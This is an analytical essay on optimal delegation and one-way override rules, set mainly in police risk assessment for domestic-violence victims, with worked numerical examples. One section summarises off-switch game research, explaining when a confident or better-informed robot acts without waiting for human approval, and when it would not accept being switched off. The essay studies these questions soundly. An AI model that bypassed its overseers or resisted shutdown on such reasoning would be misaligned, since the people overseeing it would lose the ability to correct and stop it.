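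Alonso and Matouschek (2008), in *Optimal delegation*, show that an unbroken range of permitted decisions is best when the two parties' preferences are sufficiently aligned. Their formal test, which *Optimal Defaults, Limited Enforcement and the Regulation of Contracts* (2022) restates, uses a quantity called the backward bias:

T(θ) = G(θ) × (q(θ) − E[q*(z) | z ≤ θ])

Here θ is what the agent knows, G(θ) is the probability of a value no higher than θ, q(θ) is the agent's preferred decision and q* is the principal's. If T is strictly convex, the best set of decisions to permit is a range, a single decision or nothing.

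To see where the floor should be, suppose the program estimates that a woman needs five hours of patrols a week. Her true need, which only the officer knows, is equally likely to be anything from two to eight hours. The officer always wants b hours less than she needs, and each missing hour is r times as bad as each surplus hour.

If the ministry raises a floor f slightly, women who need less than f get more surplus protection. Women who need between f and f + b also get more, and they were short of protection. Those who need more than that are unaffected, because the officer already gives them more than the floor. The costs and benefits balance when

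f − 2 = r × b

For the best floor to be at the program's estimate of five hours, r × b must equal 3.

| Cost of a missing hour, compared with a surplus hour | Officer bias that puts the best floor at the estimate |
|---|---|
| Equal | 3 hours too few |
| 5 times | 36 minutes too few |
| 20 times | 9 minutes too few |

If too little protection and too much are equally harmful, a floor at the estimate is best only when officers are so biased that they would never go above it, and the ministry could then forbid overrides altogether. If too little is 20 times as harmful as too much, a bias of nine minutes is enough to justify that floor, and a larger bias would justify a higher one. But if officers have no bias, the best floor is two hours, the least anyone could need, regardless of how the two harms compare. A one-way rule is therefore justified only if too little protection is more harmful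 than too much and there is some reason to think that officers give too little.

If officers lean toward too much protection, the rule blocks their most reliable overrides, which are the ones that reduce it. When an officer who always wants an hour more than the woman needs chooses less than five hours, she needs less than four. The ministry might cap the protection such officers can add, but at 20 to 1 the best cap is only three minutes below the eight-hour maximum.

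Other limits sometimes work better than a fixed cap or floor. *Random Cap* (Jia, 2026) gives an example in which the principal wants either 0.4 or 0.9, with equal probability, and the agent always wants 0.1 more. If the agent may choose only 0.4 or 0.9, the principal gets the right decision every time, which no cap can achieve. VioGén's four levels may have a somewhat similar effect, because an officer who wants slightly more protection has to go up a whole level. Jia also shows that a principal who knows only the average need can improve the worst case by drawing the cap at random and announcing it, but police would find it hard to justify a random limit to the women affected.

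Limiting discretion can also discourage officers from learning the facts. In *Benefiting from Bias* (Ball and Gao, 2023), the agent must make an effort to learn about the case, and has less reason to do so if the information cannot change the decision. The best set of permitted decisions may even exclude the one the agent would prefer if uninformed, so that staying uninformed is less appealing. A strict floor instead lets officers who are content with the program's level stay comfortably uninformed.

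### When needless caution uses up protection

In the 10,000-case example so far, police could protect everyone rated unsafe. Suppose instead that they have only 1,700 patrols, enough for the women the program rates unsafe, and that a patrol always prevents an attack. Protective overrides add another 1,760 women, 140 of whom are in danger.

| Arrangement | Women rated unsafe | Women in danger with a patrol | Attacks |
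|---|---|---|---|
| Program alone, 1,700 patrols | 1,700 | 800 | 200 |
| Protective overrides, 3,460 patrols | 3,460 | 940 | 60 |
| Protective overrides, 1,700 patrols assigned at random | 3,460 | 462 | 538 |
| Protective overrides, 1,700 patrols, program's cases first | 3,460 | 800 | 200 |

If police assign patrols at random among the women rated unsafe, the rule more than doubles the number of attacks it was supposed to reduce. This happens because the women it adds face an average risk of 8%, compared with 47% for those already protected. Only 60 women in danger still have a safe rating, so a ministry that looked only at ratings would think the rule had worked.

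Police could also spread the patrols evenly and visit each woman about half as often. That would still reduce attacks if the less frequent visits prevented more than 85% of the attacks that full protection would. Otherwise, they should rank the women by estimated risk and protect those at the top first. They can do this only if the file includes both the program's estimate and the level the officer chose.

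With a fixed number of patrols, the cost ratio no longer matters, because police are weighing possible attacks on some women against possible attacks on others. If an officer learns that a woman's attacker is in prison abroad and puts her risk at 1%, police could move her patrol to an unprotected woman whose risk is 8%. A hundred such moves would prevent eight attacks and allow one. A ban on all overrides that lower a woman's risk level would forbid these moves, unless police could move patrols without changing anyone's level.

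Nichols and Zeckhauser worried about the same effect in health regulation. In one of their examples, chemical A gives each exposed person a cancer risk of 1 in 10,000. Chemical B is probably harmless but has a 5% chance of carrying a risk of 1 in 1,000. An agency that uses the highest plausible estimate would prefer A, although B's expected risk is 1 in 20,000, half of A's. They also noted that new products had to be proved safe, while existing ones stayed on the market until somebody proved them harmful, which can keep a safer replacement off the market.

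Exaggerating one risk can block a rule that reduces another, and this could have happened in the 1980s. The US Environmental Protection Agency wanted to cut lead in petrol, which it expected to spare 150,000 children from potentially hazardous lead levels. Critics objected that the change might increase emissions of benzene, which causes cancer. Even with very cautious assumptions, the agency estimated fewer than four cancers a year from benzene at service stations, and further analysis suggested that benzene emissions would probably fall. Nichols and Zeckhauser thought a more exaggerated benzene estimate might have blocked the rule.

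### When would a machine accept an off switch?

An off switch is another one-way check, because a person can use it to stop a machine but not to make it do something better. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a robot that tries to do what is best for a person but is unsure what that is. The robot can take an action at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person to either allow it or switch the robot off. The action is worth U to the person, where U may be negative, and switching off is worth 0.

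*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) recounts an example in which a robot could book an expensive hotel for its owner, Alice. The robot estimates that the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anywhere from −40 to 60, so booking at once is worth 10 on average. If it asks first, Alice has a 60% chance of approving, and the bookings she approves are worth 30 on average, so asking is worth 0.6 × 30 = 18.

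Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that waiting for the person's decision is never worse for the robot if the person always decides correctly, and that it is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could turn out either good or bad. A robot that is certain of the action's value to the person gains nothing by waiting, and it will let the person switch it off only if the person never makes a mistake. As an example, they say that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone should not give the toddler an off switch.

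A person who becomes too cautious weakens the robot's reason to wait. Suppose Alice rejects every bad booking but also a share e of the good ones. Asking is then worth 18 × (1 − e), which is more than the 10 from booking at once only if e is below 44%. If the robot is more confident and expects a value between −10 and 90, booking at once is worth 40 and asking is worth 40.5 × (1 − e), so it should ask only if she rejects fewer than 1.2% of good bookings. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) likewise finds that a robot has less reason to defer if it is confident and knows the person is irrational. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that when people are not fully rational, a robot will leave the switch alone only if it is uncertain about what they want.

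Even a perfectly rational person's oversight may not give an AI reason to always wait for their decision if the AI knows things the person does not. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which an AI has code to delete some files. Only the AI knows whether the code was written for old or new computers, and only the human knows which kind of computer it will run on. Running old code on a new computer does little harm, but new code crashes an old computer. If the AI always waits, the average payoff is 1. If it runs old code immediately and waits only with new code, the average is 1.75. The AI can always wait without lowering the payoff if the human knows everything it knows, but giving the human more information that still falls short of this can sometimes make the AI wait less.

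Neth also argues that a machine designed to give extra weight to bad outcomes may sometimes avoid information, including information about what people want. He adds that a machine may misunderstand the answer when it does ask. If a confident robot sometimes hears "no" when Alice says "yes", it has the same reason to book without asking as a robot whose owner rejects good bookings.

### Expiry dates and quotas

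An expiry date can stop raises from accumulating. An officer may still raise a level, but the raise lapses after a set number of reviews unless an officer finds a reason to renew it. The table applies this rule to the 1,000 women from the repeated-review example, 20 of whom are in danger. As before, one missed attack counts as much as 20 needless protections.

| How long a raise lasts | Women in danger at a higher level | Other women at a higher level | Total cost |
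|---|---|---|---|
| No raises allowed | 0% | 0% | 400 |
| One review | 30% | 5% | 329 |
| Three reviews | 66% | 14% | 277 |
| Permanently, after ten reviews | 97% | 40% | 405 |

After ten reviews, permanent raises are slightly worse than none, while raises that last for three reviews cut the total cost by almost a third. However, a correct raise may lapse if the next few officers miss the danger, for example because they are busy. The ministry could reduce this risk by requiring a fresh assessment before a raise ends.

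Quotas limit how many risk levels each officer may raise. In the 10,000-case example, officers raise 1,760 of the 8,300 women the program rates safe, or about 21%. A quota of 10% would allow only 830 raises. If officers know which of their cases are most worrying, they can use their raises on those. If they don't, they protect 66 women in danger instead of 140, and there are still 11.6 needless protections for each one. An officer can also run out of raises in a month when several women are in serious danger.

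The ministry could instead set a quota on total protection, so that officers may raise one woman's level if they lower another's. *Optimal Delegation in a Multidimensional World* (2022) finds that linking two decisions in some way can be valuable even if the agent is too biased for either to be worth delegating separately, although a simple cap on the total is not the best link. Such trades suit a police force with a fixed number of patrols, but a one-way rule forbids them because each trade lowers one woman's protection level.

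None of these limits helps much with an officer who wants maximum protection in every case, because that officer's choices don't show who needs it most. *The optimality of (stochastic) veto delegation* (2022) studies agents whose preferences, like this officer's, do not depend on the facts, and finds conditions under which the principal should only accept or reject their proposals. For police, a supervisor would approve or reject each raise. Because waiting for approval would delay urgent protection, a raise could take effect at once and lapse unless the supervisor confirmed it within a few days.

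### Unequal burdens of proof

The ministry can also address needless caution directly by allowing relaxing overrides but making them harder to justify than protective ones. Normally, an officer should lower a level when the risk is below the break-even probability, 1 / (1 + r), where r is the cost ratio. A ministry that wants a heavier burden of proof can multiply r by a factor k:

lower the level only if the risk is below 1 / (1 + k × r)

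| Extra burden, k | Highest risk at which the officer may lower a level, at 20 to 1 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4.8% |
| 2 | 2.4% |
| 5 | 0.99% |
| 20 | 0.25% |
| No upper limit | Never |

An absolute one-way rule is the extreme case, where k has no upper limit. Fear of blame works the same way. In McLaughlin and Spiess's model, the penalty of 20 has the same effect as setting k to 2. A ministry whose officers are very afraid of blame may therefore have something close to a one-way rule without having written one.

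A heavier burden makes sense if officers' estimates of low risk are often wrong or if someone may be deceiving them. The woman whose attacker is in prison abroad has a 1% risk. Officers could lower her level when k is 2, but not when k is 5, because her risk would be just above the threshold. Few officers can tell a 1% risk from a 0.99% risk, so in practice the ministry would have to specify the evidence required, such as written confirmation from the prison, instead of a number.

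Requiring a second officer to agree also raises the burden, but how much depends on how that officer decides. An officer who sees the first opinion may simply repeat it. One who fears blame may refuse every request, which would make the rule an absolute ban in practice. In the 10,000-case example, even independent agreement between two officers would not justify lowering a level at 20 to 1 without further evidence.

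The best argument for an absolute ban is that officers would stretch any exception. Suppose the ministry lets officers lower a level when they have documents showing that the man cannot reach the woman. If a missed case counts 20 times as much as a false alarm, each proper use, when the risk is 1%, reduces the expected loss by 0.79 units. Each improper use, when the risk is 25%, increases it by 4.25 units. The exception therefore reduces the total expected loss as long as fewer than about 16% of its uses are improper. A ministry that expects more abuse than that, and cannot prevent it by checking the documents, should keep the ban.
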